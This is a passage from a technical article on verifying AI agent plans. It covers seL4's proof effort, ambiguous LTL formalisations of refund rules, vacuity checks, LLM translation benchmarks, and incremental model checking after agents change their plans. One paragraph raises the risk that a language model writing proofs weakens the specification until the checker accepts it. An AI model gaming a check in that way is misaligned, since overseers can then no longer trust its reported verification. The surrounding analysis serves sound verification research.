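The total includes the time spent building the kernel and developing new proof methods, though people often quote it as the time the proof took. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the proof at 200,000 lines, all written by hand, for 7,500 lines of C. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof did not cover the assembly code or 1,200 lines of code that start the system. NICTA estimated that repeating the verification with the tools already in place would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for building such a kernel by traditional engineering.

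Writing the specification took only about four person-months. Most of the proof effort went into invariants, facts that stay true whatever the kernel does. A very small example is that the refund plan never reaches the pair (APPROVED, 1). IC3 can find that invariant automatically, but the seL4 team had to devise more than 150, many of them interdependent, and prove that every kernel operation preserves them.

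Automatic tools can need similar help. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, calculated the longest time seL4 could take to respond to an interrupt. Their software could not work out how often many of the loops repeat or which paths through the code are impossible, so they supplied this information by hand, which they call error-prone. An engineer does the same kind of work when working out that 60 actions are enough for a bounded search of 20 refund plans.

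Most agent plans are far smaller than an operating-system kernel, so a model checker can often do the whole proof. People still have to write the constraints, and they can easily write a formula that means something other than what they intended.

### Three readings of "do not pay before approval"

C1 is one way to formalise this rule, but at least two others are plausible:

| Reading | Formula |
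|---|---|
| No payment before the first approval | approve V ¬pay |
| After each request, no payment until an approval (C1) | □(request → (approve V ¬pay)) |
| A separate approval for each payment | (approve V ¬pay) ∧ □(pay → X (approve V ¬pay)) |

The formulas disagree about the following sequences, assuming that no further payments come afterwards:

| Actions | First approval | Each request (C1) | Each payment |
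|---|---|---|---|
| request, approve, pay, close, request, pay | holds | fails | fails |
| request, approve, pay, pay | holds | holds | fails |
| request, approve, request, pay | holds | fails | holds |

The shortest formula is also the closest to the English sentence, but it protects the shop only until the agent approves one claim, after which the agent can pay everyone.

Checking the refund plan would not expose the mistake, because the plan satisfies all three formulas. The mistake would matter if a fault let the agent reuse old approvals, as in the example with the recycled request numbers, because C1 would catch the reuse and the shortest formula would not.

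A computer can find sequences like these by using the same product construction as before to search for one that satisfies one formula and violates another. Someone from the shop can then say, without reading any logic, whether "request, approve, pay, close, request, pay" should be allowed.

Published formulas can also go wrong. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, describe a system that checks a language model's plans against rules from the user. One of their templates is for the rule that nobody may cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed. In the notation used here, it is

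□(¬brown U mix)

The □ requires "no browning until mixing" to be true at every step, even after the first mixing. There must therefore always be another mixing to come, and browning can happen only at a step that is also a mixing step. If each step is a single action, the cook has to keep mixing forever and can never brown the meatballs. Deleting the □ fixes this. The formula is also correct as it stands if "mix" means the lasting fact that the ingredients have been mixed. Whether the formula is wrong therefore depends on what "mix" stands for, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

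### Rules that hold because their trigger never occurs

The same set of templates includes the rule that there is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. As printed, it reads

□(Wednesday ∧ 6pm) → ◇dinnerParty

The □ covers only the part before the arrow, so the formula means "if it is always 6 p.m. on Wednesday, there is eventually a dinner party". It is not always 6 p.m. on Wednesday, so every ordinary schedule satisfies the formula, and a checker given the printed version would accept even a schedule without a party. VeriPlan's language model may have corrected the brackets when it filled in the template.

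A constraint that holds only because its trigger never occurs is vacuously true. Misnamed actions are a common cause. Suppose the model of the refund plan calls the first action "new_request" while C1 still refers to "request". The checker finds no "request" in the model, so C1 holds even if the agent pays everyone without approval. Misnaming "pay" has the same effect. Misnaming "approve" does less damage because the checker then reports a violation for a correct plan, and someone will investigate.

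To test for vacuity, a checker can replace each action name in the formula in turn with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and rerun the check. If the harder formula still holds, the replaced name made no difference to the result.

| Change to C1 | Resulting formula | Result for the refund plan |
|---|---|---|
| request becomes true | □(approve V ¬pay) | fails on "request, approve, pay" |
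| approve becomes false | □(request → □¬pay) | fails on "request, approve, pay" |
| pay becomes true | □¬request | fails on "request" |

All three checks fail, as they should, so every name in C1 matters. If the model used "new_request" instead of "request", □¬request would hold and reveal the mistake. The extra checks take about as long as the original one.

Another test is to break the plan on purpose. If C1 still holds after someone adds the shortcut from CHECKING to PAID, the formula or the model is wrong.

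A vacuous result is not always a mistake. A rule about gift cards holds vacuously in a shop that doesn't sell them yet. If an agent writes a new list of actions for each job, most lists will trigger only a few of the shop's rules, so a rule is suspect only if no list ever triggers it.

### Can a language model write the formulas?

Few people who know a shop's policies can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate the policies. The best-known test of such translation is *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). It gave language models ordinary-language descriptions of a starting situation and a goal, such as turning a tower of blocks upside down, and had them write the same task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which planning programs can read.

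Many different PDDL files can describe the same task, so comparing the text would be misleading. The researchers' program first turns the starting situation and the goal in each file into graphs of objects and facts. It then adds to the goal graph every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and compares the result with the graphs of a correct file. GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024, had these results:

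| Test of the output | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| A program can parse it | 96.1% |
| A planner can solve it | 94.4% |
| It describes the right task | 24.8% |

Almost three quarters of the files that a planner could solve therefore described the wrong task. A planner would return a valid plan for each of them, with no sign of the error.

Many of GPT-4o's errors came from adding object types, which are common in published PDDL examples but which two of the three kinds of task didn't use, so its score of 24.8 per cent doesn't mean that it misunderstood three quarters of the descriptions. When Zuo and colleagues ignored these types, accuracy rose considerably. The best result after additional training was 34.2 per cent, from the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. These models are now old and the tasks were toy problems, so the percentages are a poor guide to current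 systems. It is still worth testing whether well-formed output is also correct, because a parser or planner cannot detect when it isn't.

Translations into temporal logic have a similar weakness. Dantas and colleagues report that leading language models write well-formed LTL more than 90 per cent of the time, but they found no study with an error rate below 10 per cent for meaning on open-ended tasks. Some translation tools reduce errors by asking the user about ambiguous requirements, and others by splitting long requirements into simpler parts, but neither approach eliminates them.

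### VeriPlan: asking the user to confirm

VeriPlan makes the user responsible for catching translation errors. The user describes a task, and GPT-4 drafts a plan and extracts the rules from the description. It fits each rule to a template, then translates it into logic and back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and asks for new versions of the others. A slider sets how strictly each rule applies, and a rule with a low setting is less likely to be included in a given check. The model checker lists the rules that the plan breaks, and GPT-4 tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

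Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who planned meals, a week's schedule or the movements of hospital patients. Each participant used the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than the version that did not let them review the rules. With that version, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because they could not correct errors in the rules. The sliders made the system more useful, but four participants did not understand what the percentages did.

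These results measure people's opinions of the plans, not how many of the plans or formulas were correct. The confirmation step could also miss errors, because users see an English sentence instead of the formula. A language model could translate the faulty meatball formula back into "do not cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed", which is what the user wanted but not what the checker will test. Showing users a few sequences that the formula allows and a few that it forbids would make such an error easier to notice.

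### U-Define: rules and preferences

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the successor to VeriPlan and replaces its sliders and templates. Users write rules in their own words and mark each as hard or soft. A hard rule must never be broken, so the system translates it into LTL and a model checker checks the plan against it. For a soft preference, such as a relaxed pace on holiday, a language model rates the plan from one to five stars and explains the rating.

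The translator for hard rules is LLaMA 7B, a small language model further trained on pairs of English sentences and LTL formulas. The researchers compared its output for 36 rules with their own translations and report an accuracy of 83.12 per cent. This figure measures how similar the text of the model's formulas is to the text of theirs, not how many formulas are correct. Deleting one "not" from a long formula hardly changes its text but can reverse its meaning.

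The translator made no mistakes with operators such as "always" and "until". In 13 cases it used the wrong name for an action or fact, such as "mom_external_battery_charger" instead of "mom_takes_battery_charger", which can make a rule vacuous. Four other translations left out a logical connective. For example, the rule that the cook must get a snack during cooking became a rule that the cook must eventually get a snack, so a snack after cooking would count.

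Twelve everyday users tried U-Define for planning holidays, weddings and dinner parties. They rated it as more useful and satisfying than a version without rules, and they needed fewer rounds of corrections. But each check of the hard rules took about three minutes, which discouraged people from revising the rules when they had only hard ones. The sample plans used to test the system had only 16 to 21 steps. Searching a fixed list of that length takes almost no time, so the language models that translate the plan and rules probably accounted for most of the wait.

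Six participants were especially frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation. They expected occasional errors with preferences, but not with rules the system was supposed to enforce.

Lee and colleagues also asked six professionals, including a construction superintendent and an accountant, to plan a task from their own work. LTL could not express many of their rules. "Stay within a $3500 budget" requires arithmetic, and "permits take one month" requires keeping track of dates. Other formal languages can express these rules, but U-Define could not check them properly. The professionals rated its performance lower than the everyday users had.

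All six also had trouble remembering and entering their rules, many of which they had followed for so long that they no longer thought about them. Some knowledge seemed too obvious to mention until the system got it wrong, as when it interpreted "one year" as twelve months instead of a nine-month academic year. Four of the six simplified their task to get through it. Several suggested saving rules for reuse or filling them in from templates, which would save typing but would not supply a rule that nobody had thought of.

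### Proofs written by machines

Software is doing more of the work of guiding proofs. In the programming language Dafny, a program includes a formal statement of what it should do, and a verifier checks whether it does. The verifier often needs hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. The benchmark DafnyBench removes the hints from working programs and tests whether a tool can supply them. Dantas and colleagues report that their 2026 system, DafnyPro, succeeded in 86 per cent of cases, 16 percentage points more than the previous best. AutoRocq uses a language model to write and repeatedly revise proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle. Researchers tested it on 641 theorems from a competition for software verifiers.

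Language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects wrong ones, and the tool can try again as often as its budget allows. The checker can't catch a formula that misstates what the shop meant, because it only verifies that the plan satisfies the formula.

The benchmark results do not show that a machine could have written the seL4 proof. DafnyBench consists of short programs whose specifications are already written, while the seL4 proof depends on many invariants that must all hold together. Building the verification tools may also take less time than the 10 person-years it took for seL4. Two people and a programming agent built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 neural-network competition, in two months. But Vibecheck does a very different job from the seL4 tools, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the time that could be saved.

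### Has the bottleneck moved to specification?

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck, relying mainly on the Planetarium result, which comes from a single benchmark and language models from 2024. They give seven of their nine principal findings the lowest certainty rating. The claim may still be right, but it needs better evidence.

For seL4, the specification took four person-months and the proof took 12 person-years. If a machine wrote the whole proof, specification would be a much larger share of the remaining human work, though no harder than before. For plans as small as the refund plan, the human work hasn't changed, because the model checker already does the entire proof and people have always worked on the constraints and the model.

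Translating rules into formulas will probably be easier to automate than deciding what the rules should be. Many of the errors U-Define's translator made were in names, and its developers suggest matching the names in each formula to those in the plan. The vacuity test catches some of the remaining errors. Neither method helps a professional who forgets a rule, or a shop that has never considered whether one approval should cover two payments. The study included only six professionals, but their difficulty is likely to be common wherever people follow rules from habit.

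Automating proofs could also make specification errors harder to find. According to NICTA, the seL4 team found about 460 errors through verification, about 150 of them in the specification itself. Testing had found only 16. The people writing the proof discovered many of the errors because a proof failed and they had to find out why. A language model's proofs will fail for the same reasons, but if the model is only required to produce a proof that the checker accepts, it may weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. The model should therefore not be allowed to change the specification, and someone who knows what the system is for should look at the proofs that fail.

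## Must a plan be verified again after every change?

A plan does not always need to be verified again after a change. If the change only removes possible courses of action, every LTL constraint that held before still holds. Most other changes need a new check, but the checker can often reuse much of the previous one.

### Agents that change their own plans

Gordon studied agents that adapt their plans while they work. Her cycle has five steps:

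1. A designer writes the plan, or a program evolves it in simulation.
2. A model checker verifies the plan, and someone repairs it if it breaks a constraint.
3. The agent starts work.
4. When circumstances change, the agent alters its plan.
5. A model checker verifies the altered plan. If it breaks a constraint, the agent tries a different alteration or repairs the plan.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat for as long as the agent works. The check in step 2 can take days without causing trouble, but the check in step 5 may delay an agent in an emergency, so Gordon concentrates on speeding up the second check. She leaves repairing plans to future work.

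Gordon cites a 1991 incident in New York to show what an unchecked change can do. The local utilities could not meet demand for electricity, and the telephone company AT&T tried to help by connecting its own generators to the grid. By her account, this caused an overload that cut off AT&T's own power, and the failure spread through the communications network until air travel stopped nationwide. People made that decision, but Gordon expected software to make more and more such decisions.

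Who alters and checks a plan depends on how the agents are organised. Gordon considers three arrangements:

- A single agent has one plan.
- Several agents share a joint plan, which is the product of their individual plans. The agent with the most computing power alters and verifies it, then sends the others a copy.
- Each agent has its own plan and alters it independently. The most powerful agent must combine the plans again before it can verify any rule about how the agents work together.

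In her example of two rovers and a lander, the lander would do the checking. The agents take turns learning, and each makes one small change at a time.

### Changes that only remove behaviour

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander deletes the action "transmit" from its plan. Gordon proves that no new check is necessary. Let S be the old plan, S′ the new one and P a constraint that S satisfies. Deleting an action or an arrow cannot create a new sequence, so every sequence that S′ permits is one that S already permitted:

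L(S′) ⊆ L(S) ⊆ L(P)

Therefore S′ also satisfies P. The argument works for every LTL constraint, because a plan satisfies such a constraint exactly when each of its sequences does. It also works for several agents with separate plans. A deletion in one plan can only remove sequences from the product, so nobody has to rebuild the product.

Deleting an arrow between a trigger and its response does not break a response constraint, because the deletion removes the whole sequence that used the arrow, including the trigger. If the shop deletes refuse from the refund plan, for example, every request leads to an approval and a payment. The plan still satisfies C1, which forbids paying before approval, and C2, which requires every request to eventually lead to a payment or a refusal.

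If every sequence that a new plan permits is also possible under a verified plan, the new plan satisfies all the LTL constraints that the verified plan satisfies. This is true even if the new plan was written from scratch rather than edited from the verified one.

The proof covers removing whole courses of action, but not deleting individual steps from one. Deleting "approve" from the fixed list "request, approve, pay" leaves "request, pay", which the original list did not permit and which breaks C1. Deleting "pay" instead leaves the request unanswered, which breaks C2.

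A plan can also satisfy every constraint but be useless. If the shop deletes request, the refund plan permits no sequences, so it cannot violate any constraint. Gordon says the learner should check that the new plan still permits at least one sequence.

That check is not enough if the shop deletes pay. The agent can still approve a claim, but then it has no next action, so the customer never gets the money. C2 still technically holds, because LTL applies only to infinite sequences and the only one left is an endless series of requests and refusals. The shop should also check that every state the agent can reach has an arrow leading out of it.

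Some requirements concern what an agent could do rather than what it does, such as "whenever the agent is checking a claim, it is able to refuse it". The refund plan meets this requirement, but deleting refuse breaks it. No LTL formula can express the requirement, because if one did, the proof above would show that the requirement still holds after the deletion.

The same is true of "a safe state can always be reached", a common requirement for robots. If a robot's plan loses the arrow that leads back to the charging station, its LTL constraints still hold, but the robot can no longer get home. Branching-time logics such as CTL can express these requirements, but the plan then needs to be checked again after a deletion.

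### Adding and moving actions

An added arrow can break any kind of constraint. The shortcut that lets the agent pay from CHECKING breaks C1. An arrow that lets the agent wait in READY breaks neither C1 nor C2, because the agent has dealt with every earlier request by the time it reaches READY. The same arrow at CHECKING would break C2, because the agent could leave a customer waiting forever. The two waiting arrows look equally harmless, so the shop needs a check to tell them apart.

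Gordon also considers changes that move an action from one arrow to another arrow out of the same state. If the action now leads to a state the agent could already reach, the agent gains no new actions or states. Such a move therefore preserves invariances, which only forbid certain actions from ever happening.

Changing where an action leads may not preserve other safety constraints. If refuse leads from CHECKING to APPROVED instead of READY, the agent gains no new action, but it can now refuse a claim and then pay it, which breaks C1. Such a change can also break response constraints. If approve leads back to CHECKING, the agent can approve the same claim repeatedly without ever paying it, which breaks C2.

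The table summarises Gordon's results. "One plan" means the plan of a single agent or a joint plan that several agents share.

| Change | One plan, invariance | One plan, response | Separate plans, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or an action | no check | no check | no check |
| Move an action to an existing arrow from the same state | no check | check | check |
| Move an action to a loop at the same state | no check | check | check |
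| Move an action to a new arrow to another state | check | check | check |
| Add an arrow or an action | check | check | check |

Moves are riskier when agents have separate plans because they can create new combinations of the agents' states. Normally, if the lander transmits while the intermediary rover is receiving, the lander then switches to its receiving state. Gordon considers a change that makes it stay in its transmitting state instead. If the far rover delivers its samples at that same step, the intermediary rover gets ready to deliver them to the lander, which may still be transmitting. The next step can then be a delivery during a transmission, which the invariance forbids, but examining the lander's plan alone would not reveal this problem.

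### Rechecking only what a change affects

For changes that do need a check, Gordon developed algorithms that start from the results of the previous check. They save time both in combining the plans and in searching the combined plan.

Her software stores each plan as a table with a row for every state and a column for every joint action (one action from each agent). Each entry gives the next state. Three plans with 45 states each have 45³ = 91,125 combined states, so with 12 joint actions the combined table has 1,093,500 entries. If one agent changes one entry in its own table, the change affects only one joint action in each combined state that includes that entry's state. The program therefore updates 45² = 2,025 entries and keeps the rest.

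The search also starts at the change, because any new violation must use the altered entry at some point. The program takes the altered action from each combined state that contains the altered state and that the previous search reached, then continues as usual.

The earlier search for violations of C1 in the refund plan reached five pairs of a plan state and an automaton state. Two of them contain READY. If the shop adds the waiting arrow at READY, the arrow leads from each of these pairs back to itself, so the new search ends after two steps and C1 still holds. If the shop adds the shortcut instead, the new search starts from (CHECKING, 1), the only pair containing CHECKING that the earlier search reached. From there, paying leads straight to (PAID, 2), which is a violation.

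When checking an invariance, the program can stop whenever it reaches a state that an earlier search has covered. It has to continue past such states when checking a response constraint, because a new arrow between two old states can complete a loop in which the response never comes.

Gordon guarantees correct approvals only for constraints on what must happen later, such as "a payment or refusal follows every request", and for constraints with no direction in time, such as invariances. She excludes constraints on what must have happened earlier, such as "an approval comes before every payment". C1 can also be read as a constraint on what happened earlier, but the search above handles it correctly because the automaton's state records whether the agent has approved anything since the last request.

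If nobody runs a new check after a deletion, the stored results may still list states that the agent can no longer reach. A later search that starts from one of these states may report a violation that cannot happen. This can block a harmless change, but it cannot let a harmful one through.

In the worst case, the new search takes as long as a full one. In the table, *N* is the number of combined states, *A* the number of joint actions, *n* the number of agents and *m* the number of states in the altered plan. *Q* is the number of states in the constraint's automaton and *B* the number of accepting states in the product.

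| Task | Full check | Incremental check |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the plans, for an invariance | *N* × *A* × *n* | (*N* / *m*) × *n* |
| Search for a forbidden action | *N* × *A* | *N* × *A* |
| Search for a missing response | (*B* + 1) × *N* × *Q* × *A* | the same |

Combining the plans is always faster, but one new arrow may lead to a part of the product that no earlier search has visited, and the program then has to explore all of that part.

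### Two tests that need no search

Gordon found an even faster method for one kind of change, which she calls generalisation. The agent keeps an existing arrow but allows an additional action on it. For example, the shop might let the agent move from CHECKING to APPROVED by a new action, fast-approve, as well as by approve. The agent can reach the same states as before, so the method doesn't need to search beyond the arrow. It works for a single agent or a joint plan, but not for separate plans, where allowing another action on an arrow in one plan can create a new arrow in the product.

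For an invariance, the program only has to find out whether the new action is forbidden. For a response constraint, it applies two rules:

- If every old action on the arrow is a response, the new action must be a response too, and it must not be a trigger.
- Otherwise, the new action must not be a trigger.

The second rule works because at least one old action on the arrow was not a response. The agent could already take that action without violating the constraint, so the response must have come from somewhere else. Taking the new action instead makes no difference unless that action is a trigger that needs a response.

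Fast-approve passes the test because approve was not a response to a request and fast-approve is not a request. Suppose the shop also wants to allow store credit as an alternative to pay. Pay, the only old action on that arrow, counts as a response under C2, but store credit does not. The change fails the test, as it should, because an agent that always gave store credit would never pay or refuse anyone.

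The test sometimes rejects harmless changes. If the shop paid in two instalments, it could replace one with store credit and still satisfy C2 with the other, but the test would reject this because it checks only one arrow. It also rejects every new trigger, so the shop could not use it to approve a second way of requesting a refund. Gordon suggests running a search when the test rejects a change, which removes the false alarms but takes longer.

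### Where the half-billion-fold speed-up comes from

Gordon tested her algorithms on random plans for three agents, using a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. She ran each algorithm 30 times, six times for each of five invariances or five response constraints. The table gives average times for plans with 45 states each.

| Change | Constraint | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
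| One entry in one agent's plan | Invariance | 0.40 s | 1–2 milliseconds | a few hundred times |
| One entry in one agent's plan | Response | 0.77 s | 0.09 s | about 8 times |
| New action on an arrow of the joint plan | Invariance | 0.21 s | 2 microseconds | about 100,000 times |
| The same, with a new search | Response | 48 min | 40 min | about 1.2 times |
| The same, with the two-rule test | Response | 48 min | 6 microseconds | about 480 million times |

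The last row is the source of the "½-billion-fold speedup" that Gordon announces near the start of her paper. She did measure this speedup, but its size depends heavily on the check she used for comparison. In these runs, the new actions often introduced triggers with no response, and the full check reported an average of 12,553 errors per run. Her version of nested depth-first search also discards its record of visited states each time it starts another inner search, so it may search the same part of the product thousands of times.

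The two-rule test stops after one verdict, so a fairer comparison would be with a full check that also stops after one verdict and that keeps its records between inner searches. In the runs without errors, Gordon's full check took 0.77 seconds for plans of the same size. Six microseconds would still be about 130,000 times as fast.

The test never approved a harmful change, but 50 per cent of its predictions for the 45-state plans were false alarms, up from 33 per cent for the 25-state plans. Gordon argues that this hardly matters, because an agent could try a long series of changes in less time than one full check would take. Her argument works if many different changes would serve equally well, but not if the agent needs one particular change and the test rejects it.

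An agent making changes of any kind could more typically expect speed-ups of eight to a few hundred times. Even these results come from unusual plans, because Gordon removed every trigger to make the response constraints vacuously true at the start. A real plan would have triggers and responses throughout, and the search after a change might have to cover more of the product.

### An earlier method for edited designs

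Six years before Gordon's paper, Sokolsky and Smolka's *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus* presented what they believed was the first incremental algorithm for model checking. They wanted engineers to avoid a long wait after each small change to a design. Their logic, a restricted form of the modal mu-calculus, can also describe what a system could do.

The program stores whether each part of the formula is true in each state. When an engineer adds or deletes an arrow, the program corrects the values next to it, then the values that depend on those, and so on until nothing changes. Loops make this harder because the values around a loop may depend on each other. In that case, the program assumes a value, follows its consequences, and undoes them if the assumption is wrong.

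The test case was a scheduler made of processes in a ring, each starting the next. Checking it for deadlock, a state with no way forward, took 0.01 seconds with two processes and 18.65 seconds with ten. The researchers then deleted the arrow that starts the whole ring. The program found the resulting deadlock in 0.01 seconds, however many processes there were. Deleting an arrow can break the requirement that no deadlock can be reached, because that requirement concerns which actions remain possible.

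In a second example, the recheck took about 75 per cent longer than the original check. The example was a long chain of states with a deadlock at the end, and the edit added one more state. The program's initial assumption proved wrong only after its consequences had spread all the way back to the start, and the program then had to undo them one by one.

Sokolsky and Smolka proved that, for a large class of incremental algorithms including theirs, the running time can't be bounded by the size of the edit alone. One new arrow can change the answer for every state in the model, and the program then has to update them all.

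### Maintaining proofs of software and neural networks

An induction proof is often easier to update than the results of a search. The proof of C1 for the refund plan rests on the claim that the plan starts in one of seven pairs and that no action leads from them to any other pair. If the shop adds the waiting arrow at READY, a program only has to confirm that waiting never leads out of the seven pairs, which is true. This check doesn't require a record of which pairs an earlier search reached, and deleting arrows cannot make the claim false.

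The same structure helps with larger programs, such as the seL4 kernel. If a developer adds an operation to the kernel, the team has to prove that the new operation preserves every invariant, but the proofs about the other operations remain valid as long as their code and the invariants stay the same. Adding an invariant takes more work, because the team has to prove that every operation preserves it. Changing the layout of data that many operations share can affect most of the proof.

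A proof can stop working even if the program hasn't changed. Automatic provers search for a proof within a time limit, and a new version of the prover may search in a different order and run out of time where the old version succeeded. The program is still correct, but an engineer has to find out why the prover fails and give it more hints. A stored certificate avoids this problem if a simpler program can check it without searching.

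Further training changes a neural network by adjusting the weights in its sums. An old proof may still be useful if it established a tighter bound than the property required. The earlier network has the output y = a + b, where a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Splitting its inputs at x = 0 proved y ≤ 1, but the property only required y ≤ 1.5.

Suppose more training changes the output to y = 1.2a + 1.3b. In each half of the split, one unit is 0 and the other is at most 1, so y is at most 1.3 and the property still holds. The verifier can reuse the split and recalculate only two bounds. If the weight of b rose to 1.6, y would be 1.6 at x = −1 and the property would no longer hold.

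In a large network, training usually changes nearly all the weights. The verifier can still try the old splits first, but it has to recalculate the bounds for every case. Small differences may grow from layer to layer until the old cases are no longer enough to decide whether the property holds, and the verifier has to split further.

### Learning that an action no longer works

In the examples so far, a developer or a learning program edited the plan. An agent may also need to change its plan because an action has stopped having the expected effect. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues built a belief-desire-intention agent that detects this and adapts.

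The agent has a description of each action that lists its required conditions and expected effects. It compares the expected effects with what it observes and keeps a log of recent results. In one example, a robot patrols waypoints 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order. An obstacle blocks the way from 0 to 1, and four times in a row the robot ends up at waypoint 3 instead. The agent then changes the expected effect of that move to arriving at waypoint 3. If the log contains different outcomes, the agent gives more weight to recent ones.

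A planning program then looks for a patch, a sequence of actions that achieves what the failed action used to achieve. Here the patch is to make the same move, which now leads to waypoint 3, and then go from there to waypoint 1. Stringer and colleagues tested this with five waypoints and a varying number of alternative routes. The agent found a patch in three of ten runs when each extra route had a 10 per cent chance of being available, and in nine of ten when the chance was 50 per cent.

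The patched plan contains courses of action that the old plan did not, so the old proof no longer applies. Suppose the robot must not visit waypoint 3 before it has inspected waypoint 2, perhaps because 3 is contaminated. The original route obeys this rule, but the patched route goes from 0 to 3 to 1 to 2 and breaks it, even though the planning program worked as specified. Stringer and colleagues warn that a patch may have side effects that prevent a later action in the plan.

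Their agent uses its patches without verifying them. It is written in a language that AJPF can check, so verification is possible in principle, but they describe AJPF as very slow and doubt that verification would be feasible when a patch is urgent. A robot with quiet periods could run the check then.

They also suggest allowing for patches in advance. Before deployment, the checker would treat each action in the plan as an unknown sequence of actions up to some maximum length, with any possible effects. If the constraints held in every case, any patch within that length would be safe. But the state space would probably be unwieldy, and developers would have to add emergency procedures for events that can never happen.

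*Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) instead restricts what can change. The agent's controller is a finite set of rules, and each type of failure has a predefined edit, such as adding a rule, deleting one or changing which rule takes priority. In a simulated inventory system with limited money, one edit repaired the erratic ordering caused by removing a smoothing rule. Other repairs helped only partly, and the procedure rejected them because they violated its thresholds or safeguards. No single edit could fix failures caused by a lack of resources.

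Garrone tests each repair on held-out simulation runs, which can miss a rare violation. If the list of possible edits is fixed, engineers could instead use a model checker to verify the result of every edit before deployment, and the agent would only have to look up the answer. Fifty possible edits would need 50 checks. Allowing two edits in a row would need up to 2,500 more, and three in a row up to another 125,000, so this works only if the agent rarely changes its rules.

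### Changes that are too large or too frequent

Incremental checking saves little if a change affects most of the plan. Retraining the language model behind an agent is one such change, since it can alter the agent's behaviour in every situation. But the proof of C1 still holds after any retraining if the language model only chooses among the arrows of the refund plan and other software prevents it from doing anything else. If the language model writes the plan itself, the next plan may have little in common with the last, and the checker may have to start again.

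The slowest of the satellite checks took more than an hour. An agent that needed a check that long but changed its plan every hour would never have a proof of its current plan. Gordon assumes that the environment changes gradually and that the agent makes one change at a time. She leaves open whether several changes are better checked one by one or all at once.

If the agent checks the changes one by one, it should make the deletions first. Every intermediate plan then permits only sequences that the final plan also permits, so the checker will not reject an intermediate plan if the final one is correct. If the additions come first, an intermediate plan may violate a constraint that the plan would satisfy again after the deletions.

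While a new plan is being checked, the agent can keep using its last verified plan. The plan in use then still has a proof, but the agent may need the new plan because the old one has stopped working. In that case, the patrolling robot would keep setting out for waypoint 1 and ending up at waypoint 3.

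## Can the plans of language-model agents be verified before they run?

A model checker needs a plan with named states and actions, which a language-model agent often doesn't have. For example, an agent handling a refund request for a broken kettle may write "look up the order, see whether the kettle is still under guarantee, and refund the customer if it is". This doesn't specify which actions the agent can take, or whether a payment needs approval. Given the same request again, the agent may produce a different plan, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Many agents also plan only one step at a time, so the whole plan exists only once the job is done.

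Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system yet gives formal guarantees for whole tasks carried out by language-model agents. Existing tools verify only a plan the agent has already written, the workflow developers have built around the language model, or the rules for which of the agent's actions are allowed.

### A plan written in ordinary language

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models translate written plans into input for NuSMV, a model checker. The translation is a Kripke structure, which is a graph of states labelled with the facts that are true in each. It takes four steps:

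1. Turn each fact in the description into a true/false variable.
2. Give the variables their starting values.
3. Describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true for the action to work, and its effects on the variables.
4. Add a counter, called the stage, that puts the actions in the order of the plan.

The language model also writes the goal as an LTL formula, ◇goal, which is true if the plan reaches the goal at some point. For the list "request, approve, pay" and the goal "paid", the structure has four states:

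| Stage | True facts | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | request |
| 1 | requested | approve |
| 2 | requested, approved | pay |
| 3 | requested, approved, paid | none |

The plan is valid because "paid" is true at stage 3. In the list "request, pay, approve", the payment has no effect because it comes before its precondition "approved" is true, so the plan never reaches its goal. The search is trivial, as it is for any fixed list with a known starting point.

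Ramani and colleagues tested the method on PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models, which they simplified to deciding whether a given plan is valid. They also asked the same language models to judge the plans without model checking. The times in the table are probably in seconds per plan.

| Language model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
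| GPT-5 | Translation and model checking | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% | 47.08 |
| GPT-5 | Direct verdict | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 15.27 |
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checking | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | Direct verdict | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% | 7.86 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of plans declared valid that are valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the method declared valid. GPT-5 with model checking had a precision of 99.44 per cent and a recall of 93.34 per cent.

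The score excludes plans whose translations NuSMV could not read. If these count as failures, GPT-5's accuracy falls from 95.89 to about 89 per cent. Out of 1,000 plans, the method would give no verdict on about 69, wrongly reject about 36 and wrongly accept about 3. GPT-5 would wrongly accept about 2 if it judged the plans directly, so model checking did not reduce wrong acceptances, the most dangerous kind of error, on this benchmark.

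NuSMV checks the translated plan exactly, so nearly all of these errors must come from the translation. If GPT-5 leaves out the rule that a payment requires approval, the checker accepts "request, pay, approve", and its proof is correct for the translated plan but not for the real one. Ramani and colleagues found translations that passed the check but didn't fully reflect what the plan meant. They argue that a direct verdict lacks a formal guarantee, but a guarantee about an unchecked translation is worth little more. A person can at least inspect the translation.

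The formula ◇paid is also weak. It is true of "request, approve, pay, pay", which pays twice, and of "request, approve, pay, cancel payment", which leaves the customer with nothing. ◇□paid, meaning that the customer is eventually paid for good, would catch the cancellation. Neither formula expresses a safety constraint such as C1, the ban on paying before approval. NuSMV could check C1 too, but the F1 score doesn't measure how well GPT-5 would translate such a rule.

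A shop could avoid much of the translation by having its engineers describe each tool's preconditions and effects once, by hand, and requiring the agent to write its plan as a list of tool calls. A program could then check each new list against those descriptions in a fraction of a second.

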